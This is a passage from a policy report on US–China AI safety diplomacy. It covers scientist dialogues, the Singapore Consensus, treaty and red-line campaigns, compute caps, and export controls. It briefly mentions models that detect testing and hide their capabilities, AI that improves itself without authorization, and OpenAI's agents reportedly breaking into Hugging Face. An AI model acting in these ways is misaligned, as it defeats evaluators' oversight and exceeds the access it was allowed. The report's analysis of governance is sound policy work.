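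An international body would coordinate the national authorities, starting with incident reports, contingency plans and a list of expert-verified safety practices. Later it could set standards and check whether each country was applying the framework. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes the statement's suggestion that countries could enforce the rules through penalties, such as denying market access to those that don't comply. A Chinese scientist who signs the statement is endorsing outside checks on Chinese developers, backed by trade penalties. This system would probably need a treaty, so IDAIS shares some aims with the treaty campaigners, though it mainly holds meetings.

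The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Lab co-hosted a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 on AI systems that deceive people or pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

The Safe AI Forum also researches what the two countries could usefully discuss. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues read 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in their original languages. They labelled each relevant passage by the risk or policy it covered, then graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. Privacy was the only major risk on which they found weak overlap. They found strong overlap on topics such as the need to tell users how an AI system works.

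These results are a reasonable guide to what to put on an agenda, but a less reliable guide to what governments want now. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material. Two countries can also use similar words about transparency and enforce very different rules. In March 2026 researchers from the forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how each country regulates advanced AI, which bears more directly on enforcement.

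### Concordia AI and the Singapore Consensus

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing founded by Brian Tse, a former affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. It connects Chinese and Western researchers by hosting events and writing with foreign partners. It ran the AI safety and governance forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025. It has also written with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, about how scientists from different countries could jointly assess AI risks.

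Concordia also played a large part in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published in July. Tse sat on the 14-member steering committee, which included five people from Chinese institutions, and one of the three lead writers works for Concordia.

The document has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes also contributed, as did staff of a Chinese research academy with direct government ties. No contributor is listed with a US government affiliation. The consensus therefore shows that American companies and scientists are willing to put their names beside Chinese ones, but it provides little evidence of the US government's position.

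The first edition, in 2025, organized safety research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, making society more resilient, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. Its priorities include:

- **Open-weight models.** Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The contributors want developers to test for this before release and to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to undo.
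- **Loss of control.** Some models can tell when someone is testing them and may hide what they can do. The contributors want tests that still work on such models, and red lines precise enough to apply in practice.
- **Cyberattacks.** They want harder tests of hacking ability, faster repair of weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and shared reporting of serious incidents.

A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. For example, an agent should have only the access its task requires, its actions should be traceable, and people should be able to interrupt it.

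None of this is binding. Bengio and colleagues call the consensus a statement of research priorities and "not a policy document". That probably helps explain why so many company employees could join it. An AI company gives up much less by agreeing that a problem needs study than by agreeing never to build a certain kind of system.

AI also comes up in broader US–China talks. The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, held in Beijing in August 2026, covered AI as well as political trust and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

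### How a dialogue works

The most detailed public advice on running these talks comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), by Guest, Aird and Heide, draws on handbooks of unofficial diplomacy and on earlier meetings of scientists. Its main model is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear arms control in 1957. All three acknowledged that they had little experience with AI safety dialogues. Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum.

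Organizers need funders whom neither country regards as partisan. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered sympathetic to communism. For talks about AI accidents, Guest and colleagues recommend inviting mostly people with technical backgrounds who hold varied views about the other country. They also suggest meeting somewhere like Singapore or Switzerland, and including people from third countries so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two rivals.

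Participants in these talks may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Facilitators point out when people are talking past each other, and can split a deadlocked meeting into smaller groups. Organizers may keep the list of participants from the public to protect people's careers, but Guest and colleagues think hiding it from governments is neither possible nor desirable.

**Choosing topics.** Some topics can lead participants to leak secrets. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes leaks about how to build a powerful system from leaks about what a country's systems can already do. A participant might reveal either on purpose, to build trust, or by accident while describing what a company is investing in. Lower-risk topics include lessons from testing models before release, outside audits, red lines, and rules for publishing dangerous research. Some technical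 topics are also fairly safe, such as how to detect abnormal behavior in a system.

After the talks, organizers can publish a summary of what participants agreed on. In the assurance game described earlier, public evidence that experts in both countries have the same fear can make restraint look less foolish.

Guest and colleagues advise against spending much time on military uses of AI, since discussing national security encourages people to see one side's gain as the other's loss. The talks between Brookings and Tsinghua deal only with national security. Both choices make sense for the people involved, because computer scientists can work on preventing accidents without discussing military uses, while specialists trying to stop an AI failure from starting a war have to discuss them.

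The results of these talks reach governments when participants brief officials, publish papers or take government jobs, but there is no fixed process. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Tsinghua talks, says that officials don't have time to hold 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies on every issue. Outsiders can explore ideas for them, and governments can then adopt or disown the results.

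Li thinks the results of the talks rarely reach policymakers in the United States, because the people who attend the talks and the people who advise Congress on China move in separate professional circles. Feith and Mahmood did not mention talks in their testimony, which fits this account. Li suggests appointing contacts between the dialogues and both countries' standards bodies, recruiting more dialogue participants into government, and briefing policymakers regularly.

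### Did the talks prepare the Geneva meeting?

MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks "helped lay the groundwork" for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. They offer no evidence for this, though the timing fits. The dialogue was in its fifth year, and Brookings had published an article about laying the groundwork for US–China AI dialogue weeks before the meeting. But Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks, so the meeting could have happened without help from Brookings.

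The strongest evidence against the claim comes from Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for seven years. In *From Geneva* he calls the Biden administration's official talks "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. Years of unofficial talks should have helped align those expectations, so either they did little to prepare the two sides or the officials didn't use the preparation. The unofficial talks may still have helped a little by giving both governments access to people who knew the subject and each other, but outsiders can't check this.

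The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons is more likely to have been influenced by the talks. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreements to emphasize human control over nuclear decisions among the dialogue's contributions. But the United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so the talks could have made a difference mainly by persuading China. To show that they did, one would need a text from the dialogue that predates the statement and, ideally, a Chinese official who says that it mattered.

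The best evidence of influence would be an official document that uses a definition or distinction first worked out in the unofficial talks. Records of briefings, or of dialogue participants joining official delegations, would also help. Overlapping topics are weak evidence, because officials and outside experts respond to the same news.

The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 will test whether these talks influence policy. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. If the governments adopt a definition of "loss of control"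 that recognisably comes from the glossary or the Munich round, that would be better evidence of influence than anyone has produced for Geneva.

### The case against the talks

#### Safety knowledge could help China build faster

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares AI safety techniques with permissive action links, the locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Sharing worked partly because experts on both sides had dealt with each other before. A lack of earlier contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it trusted the locks, which could have increased the overall risk.

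AI safety techniques are harder to share without side effects. One common method, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, can teach it to respect freedom and equality or to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model can hack could also be used to train it to hack. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips, including Chinese companies under export controls.

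Most of these techniques spread through open publication, so RAND's examples are mainly a reason to be careful about publishing. American and British laboratories published the ratings method in 2017, and Chinese developers could read about it without attending a meeting. A meeting adds the risk that a laboratory employee will reveal something unpublished, but keeping to the topics that Guest and Williams recommend would reduce that risk. A weaker reply to RAND is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques themselves. RAND partly agrees but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

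RAND recommends limiting the talks to less technical subjects, such as risk management, red lines and incident reporting, rather than stopping them. The United States might learn something about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

The more technical detail the organizers exclude, the less the scientists have to work on together. Guest and colleagues favour technical discussion because rivals find it easier to work together on a problem with a right answer than on a political dispute. RAND acknowledges that excluding technical detail does not fully solve the problem of the locks, because better risk management could still encourage China to use AI in weapons or power grids before it is reliable enough.

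#### Chinese participants can't speak freely or commit their government

Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than American ones on average, and write that these ties may limit what the Chinese participants can say. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in a similar position. Li calls such ties a practical problem for joint research, because Western scholars can't always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent analysis or the government's message.

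The objection that Chinese participants cannot commit their government is weaker, since the Americans cannot commit theirs either, and this leaves both sides free to try out ideas. Close ties to the state can even be useful if they help a warning reach Chinese officials or show foreigners what those officials might accept.

The lack of free speech is a more serious problem, but some of what Chinese participants say is still informative. One way to judge a statement is by how far it departs from the official line. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a CISS report, Xiao criticises Washington for treating technology too much as a security issue. Beijing says the same, so a reader learns little about what she thinks privately. Sun's essay is more revealing. He calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command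 systems unrealistic and says that both sides should consider the possible benefits of using AI there, which suggests that a promise of human control would still leave much to negotiate.

The Venice statement is even more informative because the Chinese scientists who signed it endorsed outside checks and trade penalties, which go well beyond their government's public commitments. Their signatures show that these measures have respected supporters in China, but not that the government would accept them.

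#### Talks lend China legitimacy and achieve little

Guest and Williams note that some American policymakers complain that the United States has to make concessions just to get China to talk. Unofficial talks require no such concessions from Washington, but they can still improve Beijing's image. In the CISS report, Xiao cites Chinese participation in international safety discussions as evidence that China is open to cooperation, and asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival. The public results are also modest. Fourteen rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have produced glossaries, reports and some general agreements, but the official talks still lapsed for two years.

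Hass replies that progress comes in jumps, after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. That may be true, but it could excuse any number of unproductive meetings. His argument would be more convincing if the conveners said in advance what they expected to achieve and by when.

A stronger defence is that the talks require little and could be valuable in a crisis. A two-day meeting of forty people commits neither government to anything, and the nuclear locks suggest that experts who already know each other can make later cooperation easier. Even Chris McGuire, whose estimates of Huawei's production support the case for chip controls, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. He also thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

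Guest and colleagues warn that critics may accuse Americans who attend the talks of dealing improperly with an adversary, which could damage their careers and credibility. President Johnson's administration kept its distance from Pugwash for fear of such accusations. If the same thing happened with AI, the talks could weaken the people in Washington who are most concerned about safety. This risk was easier to justify when there were no official talks. Now that an official dialogue exists, the conveners have a stronger case if officials use their work. A definition of an AI incident would be an obvious place to start.

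## Groups that campaign for red lines or a treaty

Treaty campaigners want governments to adopt red lines like those the IDAIS scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024, or to go further and stop the development of superintelligence. They work mostly through open letters, lobbying and draft treaties. Some people, including Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed IDAIS statements as well as both of the large public calls of 2025.

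The campaigners make four demands. The mildest is to ban specific uses or capabilities, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, while allowing other development. A conditional halt would forbid work on superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A compute cap would forbid training runs above a set number of calculations, regardless of the model's purpose. A general pause would temporarily stop the training of all more powerful general-purpose models.

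| Campaign | Main demand | Addressed to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Ban on named uses and capabilities | All governments | End of 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | Conditional halt to superintelligence | Nobody in particular | None |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Conditional halt, with a compute cap and limits on research | The United States and China first | None |
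| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence | Legislators and governments | None |
| PauseAI | General pause by treaty | Governments | As soon as possible |

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025, according to a CeSIA press release (2025). The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have the red lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then.

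The organizers offer examples of red lines but endorse none, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the list. Some examples concern how AI is used, such as for mass surveillance or in weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Others concern what a system can do, such as helping someone build weapons of mass destruction, or copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorization. The organizers think a treaty would also need a reliable way to audit compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

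Leaving the list open probably made the call easier to sign. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, but none of the leading American laboratories signed as an organization. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, was the one Chinese developer to sign. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also signed. The Chinese individuals include Yao; the policy scholar Xue Lan; Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing safety institute; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu.

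Some of these people are close to the Chinese government. Yao and Xue help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Carnegie considers the association's claim of government support credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. Their signatures show that the idea has supporters whom Chinese leaders listen to, but the Chinese government has not signed anything.

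The organizers suggest that a group of willing countries could open treaty negotiations, so they don't make an agreement depend on China. But they cite the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons as evidence that rivals can agree on a red line. They take no position on chip controls.

### The Future of Life Institute

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would cover fewer systems than the proposed pause but could last much longer, because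 it would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and under control, and the public strongly supports developing it.

The statement names no government, deadline or means of enforcement. It also doesn't specify how much consensus would be enough, so people can sign it whether they expect the ban to last three years or a century. That helps explain the range of signers. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Prince Harry also signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* lists Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the Chinese signers.

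FLI's fullest statement on China is *Panda vs. Eagle*, by its policy director, Brakel (2024). He argues that a race makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds, and that even the heads of the leading companies consider the technology a threat to humanity. Even if the winner could control it, he thinks, a country about to gain a decisive military advantage would frighten its rivals into attacking first. Brakel accepts that cooperation would be foolish if China meant to race ahead regardless. He names two influential Chinese opponents of restraint, the scientist Zhu Songchun and the science minister Yin Hejun, but thought that the more cautious side was winning "for now".

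Brakel's evidence was modest and included a letter of praise from Xi to Yao and the attention Xi gave to AI risk at a party meeting in July 2024. He wrote the essay before DeepSeek's success in early 2025, so it is of little help in judging attitudes in Beijing since then. He mentions export controls only as one subject on which the two countries disagree.

Three academics, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, offer more recent support in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warn that American racing could provoke it into joining in. Unlike campaigners who put all their effort into a treaty, they also want the United States to take some safety measures on its own.

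### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has written the most detailed proposal. Its leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. They expect most other countries to follow those two, with sanctions for some that don't. The coalition would restrict three things:

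- **Training.** No one could train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips.** No one could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Research.** Scientists could not work on making general AI more capable, or on anything that would make the agreement harder to verify. They could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

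The training cap is about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they couldn't train a new one with as many operations as R1.

A rough calculation shows why MIRI wants to restrict research as well. Suppose an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations per second, about half its peak speed at low precision. A small group with 16 of them, the most anyone could own without monitoring, could pass the lower threshold of 10^22 operations unnoticed in a week, but would need about two years to reach the cap of 10^24. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. After two years of this, the same 16 chips could match a model trained at the original cap in about 11 weeks. After five years, they would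 need three days.

Inspectors would check the research ban by interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers, with help from intelligence agencies. A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. Members could then disrupt its work by "other means at their disposal", which presumably include sabotage and perhaps force.

The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of demonstrated success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI further. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and give governments powers they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around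 10%. Someone who put it at one in ten thousand would find that trade absurd. Scher and colleagues also consider a five-year pause, which they think might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. The incident channel announced in September 2026 could be such a first step, although neither government has described it that way.

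MIRI is more hopeful about Chinese intentions in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that presents China as consistently willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. Its best evidence is a July 2026 speech in Shanghai in which Xi warned about loss of control and called for early-warning and emergency systems. China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

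Neither man offered to halt anything. The memo also contains only encouraging statements, so it can't show how Chinese leaders weigh these worries against their wish to catch up with the United States. Several of the quotations come from Yao, Xue and Yi Zeng. Xue and Zeng joined a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026. The memo makes it harder to claim that Beijing refuses to discuss the subject, but it doesn't establish whether China would keep an agreement like MIRI's.

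### ControlAI and PauseAI

ControlAI, a London campaign group, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, helped write an early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The idea of capping training compute by treaty therefore predates MIRI's draft by at least two years.

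Miotti also co-wrote *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which helps explain why people disagree about China. The paper describes three groups of experts. One expects the first country with superintelligence to be able to disarm all the others. A second agrees that the technology will be that powerful but expects it to escape its makers' control, probably with fatal results. A third expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power or threatening human survival.

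The first view is a reason to race, and Alperovitch's warning to Congress about the first country to reach recursive self-improvement is an example of it. Only the second view leads to the assurance game described earlier. People who hold the third may see little need for either a race or a halt. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who hold the first two views largely agree about how fast AI will develop but disagree about whether its operators can keep control of it. A politician could therefore move from wanting a race to wanting a treaty by changing one belief about the technology, without coming to trust China more. The MIRI researchers assume something like this when they predict that political will would follow if leaders understood the danger.

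PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. China would have to join for the pause to be global. PauseAI also signed the red-lines call, which demands much less. Organizations that signed the call therefore want at least what it demands, and may want much more.

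### How the demands apply to a self-improving model

The example in the red-lines call would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that could significantly improve itself without explicit human authorization. If an American company trained a model that could design and train its own successor with little human help, the company might answer that a manager approves every new version. Diplomats would have to decide whether a monthly signature counts as authorization and what the manager must understand before signing.

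FLI's conditional halt might not apply to this model, since it could be excellent at AI research and still worse than people at many other tasks. The ban would apply once the company used the model to build superintelligence. But a company could improve its models gradually and call each one an ordinary upgrade, so someone outside the company would need the power to decide when it must stop.

A compute cap is easier to apply. The training run would almost certainly exceed 10^24 operations, which would break the rule whatever the model can do. But the cap wouldn't stop anyone from running a model trained before the agreement took effect. MIRI's research ban would forbid using such a model to develop better algorithms, but inspectors would struggle to enforce this. Scher and colleagues expect to be able to monitor research partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the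 necessary skills. Copies of a self-improving model could do the same work inside a data centre permitted to run existing models, leaving inspectors far fewer people to interview.

They recognise this problem. In November 2025 they wrote that if developers train a system that can do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which would be more intrusive. If such systems are now as close as Goujon and Reynolds think, the draft may soon need those extra controls. A general pause has a similar gap, because it would stop the company from training the successor but wouldn't by itself switch off the existing model.

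### Common ground with control advocates

Capping training compute requires knowing where the chips are. In MIRI's draft, governments find existing chips through company records, intelligence and electricity use, and track new ones through the few firms that make them. The coalition also bans exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that don't join.

Advocates of export controls want many of the same tools. The Chip Security Act aims for chips that can verify their own location, which would help enforce either an American export ban or an international cap. The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm backs that bill, also signed the red-lines call. The policies differ mainly in whom they bind. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would enter American data centres too, and China would help run the system. But if China refused to join, the coalition would aim its export controls at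 China, and the policy would resemble Feith's with strict limits on American companies.

A cap depends heavily on finding chips. By one estimate, about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025. If inspectors found 99% of them, about 6,600 would remain. Running in one place at the speed assumed earlier, these could reach 10^24 operations in about two days. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

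So campaigners for a compute cap have reason to support action against smuggling now, even if they dislike the contest with China that motivates it. But they also have reason to worry that the controls will lead China to make more of its own chips. The coalition would then have to trace those chips through Chinese factories, which would be difficult without Beijing's help.

### What the 2026 deadline has produced

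By late November 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the red-lines call demanded. The organizers had also described a more modest goal for the end of the year: either the UN General Assembly would begin work on a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing countries would launch negotiations for a binding treaty. Neither had publicly happened.

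The nearest thing to red lines or a treaty is a declaration that Finland and Norway launched at the General Assembly on 21 September. Between 20 and 22 countries support it, according to news reports. It proposes to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The signers also want mandatory testing before release. They don't ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to *AI*, a Greek news report from enikos.gr.

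The United States and China stayed out of the declaration, as did Britain, France and India at its launch, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). ChannelNews suggests that some of the absent countries may prefer to lead their own initiative, and Britain plans to work on safety standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

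Talks on autonomous weapons, one of the organizers' examples of a red line, also went badly. On 21 November, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to discuss a possible accord for two more years, without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. FLI had pushed for formal negotiations, and Tegmark complained that governments had settled for talking about the subject "for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

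Three days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if they do, the framework will come almost a year after the campaign's deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

AI has at least moved up the diplomatic agenda. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's main debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same week, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The red-lines organizers had run six workshops in five countries, and their talks with diplomats may have helped.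 But governments had a reason to worry even without a campaign, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

The organizers point out that countries agreed to ban landmines in 1997 without the largest military powers. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because an AI treaty without the United States and China would restrict few of the developers that worry the campaigners. Each country that joined the landmine ban gave up its own mines, but countries other than those two have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

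They could still have some influence through the chip supply chain. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, addressed his own appeal for red lines to the countries in that chain as well as those where AI companies are based. The Netherlands signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But to use that leverage, the Netherlands would have to restrict exports to American chipmakers' suppliers as well as Chinese ones, and it has shown no sign of wanting to.

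## Organizations that want both chip controls and talks

Some treaty campaigners would cut off chips to countries that refuse to join an agreement. Other organizations want to restrict China's access to chips now and hold talks with China at the same time. Whether the two policies are compatible depends mostly on what the talks are for. Chip controls would be only a minor obstacle to a joint ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, because the ban would not change either country's position in the AI race. A joint limit on how fast AI improves would help determine which country stays ahead, so China has little reason to sign one if the United States intends to keep it behind permanently.

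### Who supports both

Anthropic has set out the combination in the most detail. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) compares two futures. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months and spread faster through China's economy and armed forces. To reach the first, Anthropic wants action against smuggling, chips rented abroad, loopholes in the rules on chipmaking tools, and distillation. It also supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts "when possible", and thinks "prospects for productive engagement are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

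The company's chief executive went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, then common limits agreed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". The last step has four levels, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the highest is a full pause. But Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

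Anthropic supported chip controls well before it supported slowing down. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defended them in January 2025. That December, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on the company's behalf that chips and chipmaking tools were the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. So Anthropic didn't start supporting the controls to make room for a slowdown. That doesn't make the later argument wrong, but it suggests that the company would want the controls even without talks.

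The Institute for Progress also belongs in this group, although the grid near the start of the report placed it among organizations that don't ask for talks, based on its 2025 papers about chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues now want a longer American lead partly to "increase US leverage in international negotiations". They also recommend groundwork for diplomacy and research on verification, so that governments that distrust each other could still make agreements. They aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI down outweigh the harms, so they support preparing for negotiations more than any particular deal.

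Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants to pair a targeted safety dialogue with controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible", Domino Theory reports. The United States could then write the AI rules it thinks best and press China to adopt them. McGuire speaks only for himself, and his colleague Sebastian Mallaby wants to give up the controls as part of a bargain.

For other candidates the evidence is thinner:

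- The Center for AI Safety signed the red-lines call, and its advocacy arm backs the Chip Security Act. That is a yes on both questions, though the call addresses all governments and not China in particular.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has published guides to running talks with Chinese experts. It also calculated how much H200 sales could add to China's compute, but a calculation is weaker evidence of a stance than a recommendation.
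- Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment clearly wants talks. His Foreign Affairs essay, available as QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), proposes that the two countries compare how they test models and build safeguards, without sharing what the tests find. He takes no position in it on chip controls, so he counts as a supporter of talks and not of the combination.

### Why a lead might help

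In May 2026 Bessent told CNBC that the two governments wouldn't "be having the same discussions if they were this far ahead of us". Domino Theory points out that he didn't say how much of the American lead he credits to export controls. He also didn't explain why being ahead should help. His remark could mean that the leading country can risk slowing down, or that the country behind has reason to negotiate. The evidence for these two claims is quite different.

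#### The leader can afford to slow down

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial", since American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

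Amodei also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. If each wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese companies not at all, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations of models and a 24-month lead after eight. The actual delay would be shorter, because people and older models would continue the research during the wait.

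By the same reasoning, the lead from chip controls can allow a short pause without China's consent, but a long one needs an agreement. Even the two-year lead that Anthropic hopes for would be far shorter than the decades-long pause that MIRI's draft agreement allows for.

This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but it probably does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. Chinese laboratories distil American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. Suppose this saves them six months. If American companies then kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have correspondingly less to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

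Following the leader may also explain about half of the mismatch between China's lag in chips and its lag in models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American compute at roughly 16 times China's. By the lag formula, that implies a lag of about 21 months, but the measured lag in models is six and a half months.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China in order to regulate AI, because Chinese progress depends on American progress. This dependence strengthens the case for slowing down but weakens the case for talks. The conclusion holds up better for delayed releases than for limits on development, because if American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese laboratories could keep learning from the ones already on sale. ChinaTalk expects such limits to eliminate much of the American lead, though probably not all of it.

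#### A country that is behind has reason to negotiate

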